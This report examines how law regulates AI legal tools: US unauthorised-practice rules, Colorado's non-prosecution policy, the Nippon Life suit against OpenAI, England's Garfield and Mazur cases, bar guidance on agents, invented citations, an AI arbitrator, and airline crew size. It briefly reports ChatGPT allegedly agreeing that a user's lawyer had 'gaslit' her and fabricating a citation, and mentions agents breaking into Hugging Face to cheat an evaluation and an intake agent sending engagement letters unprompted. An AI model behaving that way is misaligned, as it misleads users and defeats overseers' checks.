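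## Legal advice from software: the rules on unauthorised practice

The FDA reviews software for mammograms before it goes on sale, but nobody in the United States does the same for legal software. American lawyers rely instead on state laws against the unauthorised practice of law, which forbid people without a licence from doing legal work reserved for lawyers. Bar associations have used these laws against other occupations for about a century, and against software publishers since the 1990s. In March 2026 an insurance company used one of these laws to sue OpenAI over legal help that ChatGPT had allegedly given a claimant.

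### What American law reserves for lawyers

In the nineteenth century some states let almost anyone practise law. New Hampshire gave the right to every citizen over 21 in 1842, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). Illinois was stricter, and in *Robb v. Smith* (1841) its Supreme Court rejected a brief that an unlicensed agent had signed. The court said the licensing law protected the litigant against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Companies later began doing legal work outside the courtroom without lawyers, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services to customers.

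Rules on unauthorised practice reserve a wide range of work for licensed lawyers. The Illinois Supreme Court's definition of legal practice, which Nippon Life (2026) quotes in its complaint against OpenAI, covers preparing court papers and legal documents of all kinds and, "in general, all advice to clients" on legal matters. People may represent themselves, but an unlicensed friend who advises them and drafts their papers breaks the law.

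State supreme courts have final authority over the rules on unauthorised practice in nearly every state, and they usually leave enforcement to bar committees, disciplinary agencies or prosecutors. Most states treat unauthorised practice as both a civil and a criminal offence, but enforcement is rare and often begins with a complaint from a lawyer rather than from a customer who got bad advice. *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for regulators from a legal reform institute at the University of Denver and a centre at Duke University, reports these findings. It argues that the rules protect consumers but also shield lawyers from competition and, because they are so vague, deter people who might build useful tools.

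### Information and advice

American lawyers distinguish "legal information", which anyone may publish, from "legal advice", which applies the law to one person's facts. A website may publish the deadline for answering an eviction notice, but it is probably practising law if it tells a tenant that her notice is invalid and what to file in reply.

The law distinguishes general guides from individual advice partly because readers of a guide must decide for themselves whether it fits their case, whereas clients trust their adviser to have done that. American courts are also reluctant to restrict publishing. In 1967 New York's highest court ruled that Norman Dacey's *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions, was not legal practice, because Dacey had not advised any particular reader.

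Chatbots fit badly into the distinction between legal information and legal advice. Berman's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* quotes Lucian Pera, a former chair of the American Bar Association's Center for Professional Responsibility, who argues that "AI isn't UPL" (unauthorised practice of law) because anyone, "or, in this case, anything", may give out legal information. But a chatbot that reads a user's lease and says whether the landlord has broken it is applying the law to one person's facts. A policy group convened by the National Center for State Courts concluded in *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025) that the distinction "simply no longer makes sense".

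The rules also give developers a reason to make their products worse. The Los Angeles Superior Court had a tool that explained people's options for traffic tickets in general terms. Bednarz and colleagues report that use more than tripled after the court redesigned the tool to look up a person's own ticket and offer options for that case. A family law chatbot that could not see the facts of a case was only 60% accurate, too unreliable to release. A cautious company would still build a tool that ignores the facts of a case, since it stays closer to "information".

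### How the bar lost some of its control

The organised bar divided legal work with other occupations in national agreements made between 1937 and 1944, but it was less accommodating towards automobile clubs, which offered their members legal help. The Stanford law professors Nora Freeman Engstrom and James Stone, whose history the toolkit summarises, found that the clubs handled tens of thousands of claims a year until bar associations drove them out during the Depression. There was no documented evidence that the clubs had harmed their members.

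Competition law ended the agreements. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), a case about minimum fees, the US Supreme Court held that lawyers were not exempt from antitrust law. After that ruling, an agreement between two occupations to stay out of each other's markets looked much like one between two companies. Under pressure from the Justice Department, the American Bar Association withdrew from its agreements over the next few years.

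Bars could still enforce the licensing laws themselves, but *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) made this riskier by denying antitrust immunity to practitioner-run boards that the state does not actively supervise. The board in that case was run by dentists and had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. A state bar run by lawyers is in a similar position when it orders a software company to stop selling legal documents.

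### Quicken Family Lawyer and LegalZoom

Quicken Family Lawyer was a home computer program that produced wills, leases and other documents by asking the user questions and adapting a form to the answers. A committee that the Texas Supreme Court appoints to enforce the licensing law sued the publisher, Parsons Technology. In January 1999 a federal judge ruled that selling the program in Texas was unauthorised practice. The judge thought the program went well beyond a printed form with instructions, because it selected what to put in the document.

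The Texas legislature reversed the bar committee's court victory within months. It excluded computer software from the definition of legal practice, provided that the product clearly states it is no substitute for an attorney, and an appeals court then lifted the ban. The new condition did little for consumers, because a warning does not make a will valid and Texas did not require anyone to test the program.

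LegalZoom sold a similar service online. In *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011), a federal judge in Missouri refused to dismiss customers' claims that the company was practising law. The judge reasoned that LegalZoom did more than sell blank forms for customers to fill in, because it produced the documents itself from their answers to its questions. LegalZoom then settled the case.

The North Carolina State Bar told LegalZoom in 2008 that its document service was illegal. The company sued, and after the dental board ruling in 2015 it also brought an antitrust claim. They settled that October, and LegalZoom could keep selling documents if a lawyer licensed in North Carolina reviewed its blank templates and it told customers that the forms did not replace a lawyer's advice. This is rule approval, since the lawyer checks the template and nobody with a licence has to check an individual customer's will.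 The lawyer can catch a clause that is invalid in North Carolina, but will not find out that a customer misunderstood a question about who owns the house.

### Is it still legal practice if a machine can do it?

In *Lola v. Skadden* (2015), David Lola, a lawyer on a temporary contract, sued for overtime pay. He had reviewed documents for a large lawsuit by looking for set search terms and sorting them into categories chosen in advance. Federal law gives most employees extra pay for long hours but exempts practising lawyers, so Lola argued that this work was not the practice of law. A federal appeals court let the claim go ahead, reasoning that practising law takes at least some independent judgment and that someone whose tasks could be done "entirely by a machine" is not practising it.

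The argument assumes that machines do not exercise legal judgment. That was safe to assume in 2015, when the machine in question searched for keywords, but language models now draft whole contracts and court papers. If a model can draft a competent lease, either the model exercises something like legal judgment or drafting a lease never required any. On the second view, much of what Illinois reserves for lawyers is not legal practice. An unlicensed person could then draft the lease by hand, since a machine could have done it, and the profession's monopoly would shrink whenever a better model came out.

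No court has to accept this. The remark about machines recorded a point that both sides had conceded at the hearing, and the court decided only that Lola's case could continue. The judges were probably using "a machine could do it" to mean "it takes no thought", which was reasonable at the time but is no longer accurate.

If the profession can no longer claim that only lawyers are able to do legal work, it can still defend its monopoly on the grounds that lawyers are accountable for their work. A lawyer owes the client loyalty and confidentiality, owes the court candour, and can lose their licence for breaching these duties. This argument doesn't depend on machines being bad at law, but it supports a narrower monopoly than the present one, because a lawyer would have to answer for the work but not do it.

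One of the NCSC paper's three proposals would narrow the monopoly even further. States would punish unlicensed people for advising or representing others only if they also presented themselves as lawyers. Software companies could then sell legal help outside the courtroom as long as they did not call their software a lawyer. The other two proposals would leave states more control. A state could permit vetted AI tools that meet rules on disclosure and data security, or set up a "sandbox", in which companies try out services under a regulator's supervision and report the results.

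### Colorado's promise not to prosecute

In September 2025 Colorado's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel became the first American regulator to adopt a general policy of not bringing prosecutions over certain legal software for people who represent themselves, such as tenants in a dispute with a landlord. The office enforces the rules on legal practice for the state's Supreme Court. According to Berman, lawyers must supervise the developers, and the developers must clearly disclose that they are not lawyers. The policy expires after three years.

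Supervision by a lawyer could mean different things. Bednarz and colleagues write that well-designed legal tools involve lawyers "at the design or review stage". A lawyer at the design stage approves rules, as in the LegalZoom settlement, while one at the review stage may see what the tool told a particular tenant. Requiring supervision also guarantees lawyers some of the work, much as the American College of Radiology's proposed registry would have given the college a role.

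Colorado could act quickly because the policy left the law unchanged, but for the same reason the policy gives companies little security. A company cannot use it as a defence if a private party sues, and a later head of the office could withdraw it. In states where unauthorised practice is also a crime, a promise from the bar's regulator would not bind a criminal prosecutor. Colorado avoids this problem because it enforces its rules only through civil proceedings.

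A more serious weakness is that Colorado will learn little about whether the tools help people. A sandbox requires companies to report outcomes, but according to the toolkit, a non-prosecution policy relies on complaints, independent research and whatever data companies volunteer. Tenants who lose their homes because of bad advice may never realise the advice was bad, so few would complain. When the policy expires in 2028, the state could have little evidence for deciding whether to renew it.

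The toolkit recommends at least four conditions for any such policy: disclosure that no attorney is giving advice, openness about privacy, informed consent, and limits on what the tool does, particularly in high-risk areas. It favours tools built for legal problems over general chatbots, which may give wrong answers that sound confident. The only major lawsuit so far concerns a general chatbot.

### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

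Graciela Dela Torre claimed long-term disability benefits from Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. In January 2024 she settled, giving up all further claims in return for a payment, and the court closed the case permanently. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen it, and he explained that this was impossible.

Nippon Life alleges that she then uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". The chatbot agreed, and she dismissed her lawyers and used it to draft a motion to reopen the case. The complaint lists 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements that she prepared in that case with ChatGPT's help, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. When the court refused her motion, she brought a new lawsuit. Her filings included a citation that ChatGPT had made up.

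The company sued OpenAI on 4 March 2026 for interfering with the settlement, abuse of the court process and unlicensed practice of law. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that the company wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ, OpenAI argued that a chatbot is not a lawyer and cannot practise law, since it is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill to apply.

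Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency, because it also praises ChatGPT as a tool that "advances access to justice". Both claims can be true, since a printed form is useful and has no knowledge. But a printed form would not have told Dela Torre that her lawyer was misleading her. Nippon Life's stronger reply is that it sued the company that designed and sells ChatGPT, not the chatbot itself. What OpenAI provides to customers matters more than whether ChatGPT has knowledge of its own.

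Much of the argument has been about whether an AI system can intend anything. Nippon Life cites OpenAI's own report on agents that broke into the company Hugging Face, which described the agents as acting deliberately to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI answers that persistence is not enough to show intent and that the AI would have to desire the outcome. Intent matters for the claim about the settlement because Illinois law requires that the defendant knew of the contract and intentionally induced someone to break it. It matters less for the licensing claim because the part of the statute quoted in the complaint forbids practising without a licence and does not mention motive.

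Nippon Life may have made that claim harder by relying on the nineteenth-century act, under which "no person" may practise without a licence, rather than the 1917 act against corporations, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. The court appears not to have ruled on OpenAI's motion by early December 2026.

Even if Nippon Life wins, the case will provide little evidence of whether the licensing rules protect consumers. The company is the opponent of Dela Torre, the ChatGPT user, and is suing to recover its legal costs. Dela Torre also had a lawyer, who had given her the correct answer. If the allegations are true, she was harmed because the chatbot agreed with her instead of telling her that her lawyer was right. OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025 to forbid using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, but this mainly leaves users to distinguish information from advice, which they may not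 know how to do.

### England: Garfield and the Mazur case

English law reserves much less. The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved activities, and general legal advice is not one of them, so a company can offer it through a chatbot without a licence. Stephen Mayson, a legal scholar whom Nelson quotes in New Law Journal, called the six "historical anachronisms" that often resulted from political bargaining centuries ago. One of the six is the conduct of litigation, which includes formal steps such as starting a court claim.

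In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that delivers its services through AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Its software can write a reminder letter, a formal demand and the court claim, and prepare documents for a hearing. It may not suggest case law, because the SRA saw a high risk of invented citations. The client must approve each step, and named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces. Like any other law firm, Garfield must carry insurance.

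The client's approval differs from case sign-off because the client is usually not a lawyer. A plumber can confirm that the customer owes £2,000 and that it is worth suing, but is unlikely to notice that the claim names the wrong company as defendant. The solicitors would have to catch that mistake. A few months later, a much larger dispute arose over how closely English law requires them to check.

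The Mazur case began as a dispute over unpaid legal fees, in which an unauthorised employee had handled the claim. On 16 September 2025 the High Court held that such employees could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* says this "sent shockwaves" through the profession, because firms had routinely delegated such work and might have been committing a crime. Law centres, which give free legal help, were particularly exposed because some have up to five unauthorised staff for each authorised one, according to Taylor Wessing's *who can do what in litigation* (2026).

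The Law Society, which represents solicitors, and the SRA defended the High Court's distinction on appeal. The Law Society at first argued that a solicitor had to approve the documents in every case before anyone else could start proceedings, even when a deadline was about to pass and nobody could reach the solicitor. The SRA then accepted an exception for work such as simple debt claims, where rigorous systems might mean that a solicitor didn't need to see every document, and the Law Society adopted the exception.

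On 31 March 2026, the Court of Appeal rejected the distinction in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026). Sir Colin Birss separated the tasks of litigation from "carrying on" litigation, which means directing, controlling and being responsible for those tasks. A solicitor may delegate any of the tasks but remains responsible for them. The solicitor will need to approve some work in advance, but for routine work it may be enough to meet the employee regularly and check a sample. Lady Justice Andrews warned that there is still an offence if the unauthorised person is really running the case, as LexisNexis (2026) reports.

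Mazur was about employees, and the court did not decide whether a solicitor can also delegate to software. Its reasoning applies fairly well to software, because it depends on the solicitor's continuing role rather than on who or what performs the task. If courts extend it, a firm like Garfield could issue routine debt claims that no solicitor had read, provided that a solicitor controlled the system and checked enough of its work. Sampling would catch a common fault more easily than a rare one. By the rule of three, a solicitor who checks 100 claims and finds no mistakes can be confident only that fewer than about 3% of claims contain a mistake.

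The Court of Appeal's press summary of *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026) explains that people representing themselves have no right to delegate the conduct of litigation to an unauthorised third party. A chatbot may advise them, because giving legal advice is not a reserved activity. If an AI agent also filed and served their court papers, a judge might have to decide whether its provider had done something purely mechanical, like a postal worker delivering a claim form, or had taken responsibility for the litigation.

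### Protecting people who have no lawyer

In the United States, the case for allowing more legal software starts with how few people have a lawyer. According to the NCSC paper, at least one side has no lawyer in more than three-quarters of civil cases in state courts, and as many as 95% of defendants in debt collection cases lose by default, usually because they never respond. Volunteering could not meet the need, since the toolkit estimates that each American lawyer would have to raise their unpaid work from about 30 hours a year to more than 900 to give every household with a legal problem even some help.

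A program that gets a basic answer filed on time could be a large improvement for a debtor who would otherwise ignore the claim, even if a lawyer would write a better answer. The fair comparison in that case is with no help at all, as it is for retinal screening in clinics that have no eye specialist. For someone like Dela Torre, who already had sound advice, that comparison would overstate the software's value. Bad filings also burden judges and opponents, who have to deal with them even when they have no merit. Two studies that Kalish cites flagged AI writing in over 18% of filings by people representing themselves.

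Neither side has good evidence about outcomes. The bar has rarely shown that its unlicensed competitors harmed anyone, but the NCSC paper says that few AI legal tools have been rigorously studied and that many were released with little sign of testing. Because so many people get no legal help, I think the better policy is to allow narrow tools for common problems, with a named person or company liable for errors and a duty to report what happens to users. Colorado has part of the liability requirement but no such reporting duty.

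Garfield has responsible solicitors and insurance, but it works for creditors. It makes suing over a small debt cheaper, and the people being sued may be no better able to respond than before. They can ask a chatbot what to do, but they have to file the defence themselves unless they find a regulated firm to act for them.

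## Court filings and judgments: the lawyer's signature and the judge's decision

Laws on unauthorised practice restrict software that advises the public. Lawyers may use much the same software in their own work, on the understanding that a named lawyer is responsible for anything the AI drafts. This arrangement, case sign-off, needed almost no new law, because a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court already certifies that its claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. A judge can punish a false certification whether a person or AI wrote the text.

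### The American Bar Association's opinion

Most states base their rules of conduct for lawyers on the model rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), which cannot itself discipline lawyers. In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies six existing duties under those rules to generative AI and creates no new ones.

Competence requires a lawyer to understand reasonably well what a particular tool can and cannot do. How much checking a lawyer must do "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task", according to a passage quoted by Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company. Some tools learn from what users type and could reveal one client's secrets to somebody else, so a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before giving such a tool confidential information. A standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough.

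The duty of communication requires a lawyer to answer a client who asks about AI, and to raise the subject unasked if the output will influence an important decision. Candour to the court means the lawyer must check citations and correct false statements. The duty of supervision requires managers to set clear policies and train their staff. Under the duty on fees, a lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes prompting a tool to draft a pleading may charge for those 15 minutes and for reviewing the draft, but not for the hours saved.

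Candour is the easiest of these duties to enforce, because a breach appears in a document that the judge and the other side both read. Breaches of confidentiality are harder to detect, since a client may never find out that their lawyer typed confidential information into a chatbot.

### California's rules for agents

In an August 2025 letter, the California Supreme Court told the State Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, to consider moving its 2023 AI guidance into the official comments on the rules of conduct. The court also asked about "agentic AI", tools that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human intervention. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) includes the letter and new guidance, which the bar's trustees approved in May 2026.

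Under the guidance, a lawyer who gives a system more autonomy must supervise it more closely. An agent may prepare a court document, but a lawyer must review and approve it before it goes to the court. Lawyers may not let an agent file documents or communicate with a court by itself, or send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. They must also limit which emails and client files the agent can access.

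A broader requirement, that lawyers "remain responsible for reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings", is harder to apply. Suppose that an agent sorts 20,000 emails by whether they are relevant to a lawsuit. A lawyer who spent a minute checking each one would need 333 hours, so the agent would have saved very little time. A lawyer who read only the emails it selected would miss any relevant ones it had left out. The guidance does not explain how to choose between these approaches. English solicitors have a clearer rule for supervising staff, because the Court of Appeal's Mazur ruling lets them check a sample of routine work.

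The bar's ethics committee may have noticed the difficulty. LawNext (2026) reported the committee's March draft of the new comments under the headline *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output*. The committee revised the draft after a public consultation, and the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the new version. Under the revised comment on competence, lawyers would exercise "professional judgment" about every aspect of using AI but would have to verify only the authorities they cite. Another comment would require them to confirm that no authority they cite to a court is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context. The second consultation closed on 6 August 2026. The state's Supreme Court has the final say and appears not to have adopted the comments by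 early December.

### Oregon's rules for client intake

The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) allows lawyers to use chatbots for marketing and client intake (collecting a prospective client's details). The lawyer must understand how the chatbot stores information and be able to monitor and change its replies. The chatbot should not give legal advice or exaggerate the lawyer's record. The bar wants lawyers to review all the chatbot's conversations promptly and to interview each prospective client before taking the case.

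In Oregon, a person who reasonably believes they have a lawyer may legally be a client, so a convincing chatbot could create a client without the lawyer knowing. The bar gives the example of an AI agent with the goal of signing up clients, which might send an engagement letter without telling the lawyer. The bar considers it prudent to require a lawyer's approval for such actions.

Oregon therefore combines sign-off for actions with monitoring for conversation. Monitoring protects visitors less than it might seem to. If the chatbot tells a visitor at midnight that there is no hurry to sue, the lawyer who reads the transcript the next morning can correct the mistake only if they can still reach the visitor.

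Oregon's bar also warns that a chatbot that tries to give legal advice could implicate the lawyer in unauthorised practice. Alabama's bar gives a similar warning. National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) reports its example of a law firm's chatbot that gives visitors specific legal advice without attorney review and does not disclose that it is not an attorney. In such a case, rules that usually stop non-lawyers from practising law could apply to a law firm.

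### Invented citations

The best-known case in which the lawyer's signature failed as a safeguard is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline. As Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote, "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name was on a fake opinion.

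Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill AI, up from 1,455 on 17 May. That is five new entries a day, close to the five or six that Ochsner reported for the previous December in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The growth of the database as a whole no longer seems to be accelerating. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers.

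Most lawyers who had to pay did not pay much. Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000 among the 158 American lawyer entries that listed a sum, and a maximum of about $110,000. Courts have been harsher with lawyers who hide the problem. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, adding that an early admission might have reduced the penalty. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

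Policies and training do not reliably prevent made-up quotations in court filings. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had written rules for using AI and trained over 200 staff. When he learned that his filing contained made-up quotations, he removed the quotation marks but did not correct what the filing said about the cases.

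### What the count can show

Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI, so the database cannot give an error rate. Roughly,

entries = N × f × c,

where N is the number of filings prepared with AI, f is the share that still contain invented material when they reach the court, and c is the share of those that somebody catches and a judge writes about. Take a million filings. If one in 1,000 contains a fake and courts catch half of them, there will be 500 entries. If ten in 1,000 contain a fake and courts catch one in twenty, there will also be 500, although lawyers are checking ten times as badly.

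Each entry involving a lawyer shows that the lawyer's check failed and a later one worked. A rising count may therefore mean that judges and opponents have become better at looking. No one knows how many fakes get past them. They probably catch fewer when the opponent has no lawyer, is just as careless, or has a lawyer without time to look up the cases. In June 2026, Amir reported in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that a judge had removed the lawyers on both sides of a dispute.

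The database also covers the errors that are easiest to find. Anyone with access to a legal database can check in about a minute whether a cited case exists, and Charlotin has built software that does this too. It is fair to punish lawyers who skip such an easy check.

Checking that a real case supports the argument takes longer because somebody has to read the case. Research tools made for lawyers usually search real legal sources before answering, but a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that they still hallucinated 17–33% of the time. A lawyer who confirms only that a case exists can miss these mistakes. Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* (2026) mentions answers that cite a real case for a point it does not discuss, or that present an argument the court rejected as if it were the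 court's ruling.

A lawyer's judgment about whether to settle, or which of two arguments to lead with, is hard to check because the answer cannot be looked up and good lawyers disagree. A client whose lawyer accepted a poor strategy from an AI tool may lose without learning that there was a better one.

Evidence can mislead a court even when every fact in it is accurate. In an English assault case described in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked it for a personal statement that would "achieve the highest sentence". A judge reading such a statement could mistake emotions that a machine wrote on request for the mother's own. The Court of Appeal said no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but it left the four-year sentence in place.

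New rules have concentrated on citations, which are easier to check than legal reasoning. Florida now requires filers to verify that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". If lawyers comply, or if AI tools stop inventing cases, the number of filings that cite invented cases will fall. That would be welcome, but it would reveal little about whether lawyers are reviewing the reasoning.

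### Judges

Under guidance first issued in December 2023, judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for anything produced in their name. They may use AI to summarise text but are advised not to rely on it for legal analysis. The same month, Canada's Federal Court promised not to use AI in making its judgments and orders without first consulting the public. That promise applies to the whole court, whereas the English guidance lets each judge decide how to use AI within its limits. American guidance can be weaker still. The Ohio Board of Professional Conduct's *Artificial Intelligence for Lawyers and Judicial Officers* (2026) is nonbinding advice from the board's staff and does not represent the views of the state's Supreme Court.

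All of this leaves the decision with a human judge, but a judge's work is checked later than a lawyer's. An opponent can challenge a fake citation in a lawyer's filing before the judge rules. If the fake is in the ruling, the losing party has to notice it and then ask the judge to withdraw the order, or pay for an appeal. In 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew error-filled orders that members of their staff had drafted with AI. Lawyers in the cases had pointed out the mistakes after the orders were issued.

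Judges can also sign decisions that contain ordinary errors. Mach (2026), in *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*, reports on an audit of the same Canadian court that made the promise about AI. Judges had signed the decisions, whatever caused the inaccuracies, and the chief justice said the court would review the cases.

### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private arbitrator decide their dispute, and courts usually enforce the decision, called an award. On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit that runs arbitrations, opened an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Mayer Brown (2025) calls it the first tool that a major arbitral institution has used to generate awards, and says the association trained it on more than 1,500 construction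 awards.

Both parties must agree to use the AI Arbitrator, either in their contract or after a dispute begins. They submit their documents, and the AI summarises the case. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) explains that the parties then comment on the summary, and a human arbitrator considers the summary and comments before confirming the structure of the award. The AI drafts the award, including the reasoning. The human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and signs it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026).

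Despite its name, the AI arbitrator recommends a decision and a person makes it, which is the same case sign-off that lawyers apply to their filings. Asking the parties to check the summary is a good idea because a subcontractor will notice if it omits an unpaid invoice, while an arbitrator new to the dispute might not. The reasoning gets less scrutiny, because only the arbitrator has to approve it before it binds the parties, and American courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds. An arbitrator who starts from a finished draft may also be less likely to reach a different result, a risk that experiments on human checkers have examined.

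In an October 2025 leaflet, before its AI arbitrator service opened, the American Arbitration Association (2025) advertised savings of 20–25% in time and at least 35% in cost. These figures were forecasts, and the AI arbitrator had still not produced an award by March 2026.

### Does consent explain why arbitration moved first?

Parties choose whether to use the AI arbitrator, and those who dislike the idea keep the ordinary process. Their consent answers the objection that AI is being imposed on them. A court that let AI draft its judgments could not avoid that objection, because a defendant cannot opt out of a judge.

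The kind of dispute probably explains the AAA-ICDR's use of an AI arbitrator better than consent does. Every arbitral institution depends on consent, yet according to Mayer Brown several others had issued guidelines on AI without deploying anything similar. Evenchik, Brauer and Martin (2025), in *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, note that a single arbitrator typically handles these small cases for a fixed fee, which gives everyone a reason to save time. The arbitrator does not have to judge any witness's honesty in person. The association also had many past awards to train the system on and could change its own procedure without asking a legislature or a supreme court.

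Quinn Emanuel attributes the service's lack of awards partly to the need for both sides to agree to use it. A company that owes money and benefits from delay has little reason to choose a faster process. Writing the agreement into construction contracts would solve this, but a small subcontractor who signs a main contractor's standard terms may have no real choice.

Parties who consent to the process also cannot know how carefully the arbitrator will carry it out. A Canadian court has set aside an award because of overreliance on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect overreliance without an obvious sign such as an invented case. Parties who choose the AI arbitrator know that software wrote the draft, but they cannot tell from the signed award whether the human arbitrator spent minutes or hours on it.

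## Airline crews: how three became two, and why two have not become one

A large airliner has two pilots, who check each other's work and the autopilot's. Many airliners once had a third crew member, the flight engineer, and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the North American pilots' union, tried for years to keep three people in the cockpit of every new jet, but lost that argument in 1981. Manufacturers now want to let one pilot fly alone for part of a flight, and perhaps eventually for all of it. Pilots' unions oppose this, and a 2025 European study concluded that nobody could yet show that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two.

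### The third seat

The first flight engineers were mechanics who travelled with the aircraft. Pan American put them on its Latin American routes in 1933 because airfields there had few repair facilities. In 1940 TWA gave the job a different purpose, using an engineer on the Boeing 307 to take over manual tasks from the pilots.

Cockpits were becoming more complex. According to FAA's *World* (1981), the US Federal Aviation Administration's staff magazine, the pre-war DC-3 had 188 dials, switches and other items that needed the pilots' attention. Lockheed's Constellation, which entered service in 1946, had 629. Lockheed gave 395 of them to a flight engineer with a separate panel, leaving 234 for the pilots.

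After a series of fatal crashes in 1947, American regulators required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. Weight was a poor guide to workload, and the rule left out the 73,000-pound DC-4, the aircraft in most of the crashes. The rule did cover the heavier DC-6, but that aircraft had no engineer's panel, so the engineer sat in a spare seat, out of reach of the controls. The regulators said the engineer would still be an extra pair of eyes.

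The third cockpit seat, the flight engineer's, could go to a mechanic or a pilot, and the two had separate unions. In 1956, shortly before jets arrived, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) decided that everyone in a jet's cockpit must be a pilot. Its members had reason to fear for their jobs, since one Boeing 707 could do the work of three older DC-7s without needing more pilots. American Airlines kept its mechanics but, to avoid a strike, added a fourth crew member, a pilot with no meaningful duties. When the flight engineers went on strike, ALPA members crossed their picket lines and took their seats. ALPA ended up with the third seat at all but four U.S. airlines.

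By then automation was making the flight engineer unnecessary. In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight rule with an assessment of crew workload on each type of aircraft, which allowed manufacturers to design for two pilots by automating most of the engineer's duties and giving the pilots the rest. Boeing later designed the 757 and 767 to operate and monitor their own systems and report their status to the pilots. It claimed the aircraft would do this more reliably than a third crew member.

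ALPA's policy from 1966 was that every new type of jet needed three pilots. It won a third pilot on the Boeing 737 at several airlines, but that pilot had no work to do, and most of the airlines cut the position through arbitration or bargaining. Wien, an Alaskan airline, cut it after a 21-month strike. United kept three people in its 737 cockpits until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

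### The 1981 task force

In August 1980 the FAA certified a new jet, the DC-9-80, for two pilots, and the pilots' union, ALPA, objected. The following March, President Reagan gave a task force 120 days to decide whether two people could fly the new jets safely. Its members were John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general.

ALPA argued that a third person added a margin of safety by sharing the work, looking out for other aircraft and covering for a pilot who fell ill, though it did not argue that two-person crews were unsafe. Manufacturers and airlines replied that a third person with little to do could get bored and distract the others.

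The task force could compare two-person and three-person crews because airlines were already using both. In 1980 two-person crews flew 42% of scheduled airline passenger departures in the United States. In *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) analysed 230 accidents involving American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. They counted 74 as crew-related, meaning that investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

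| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

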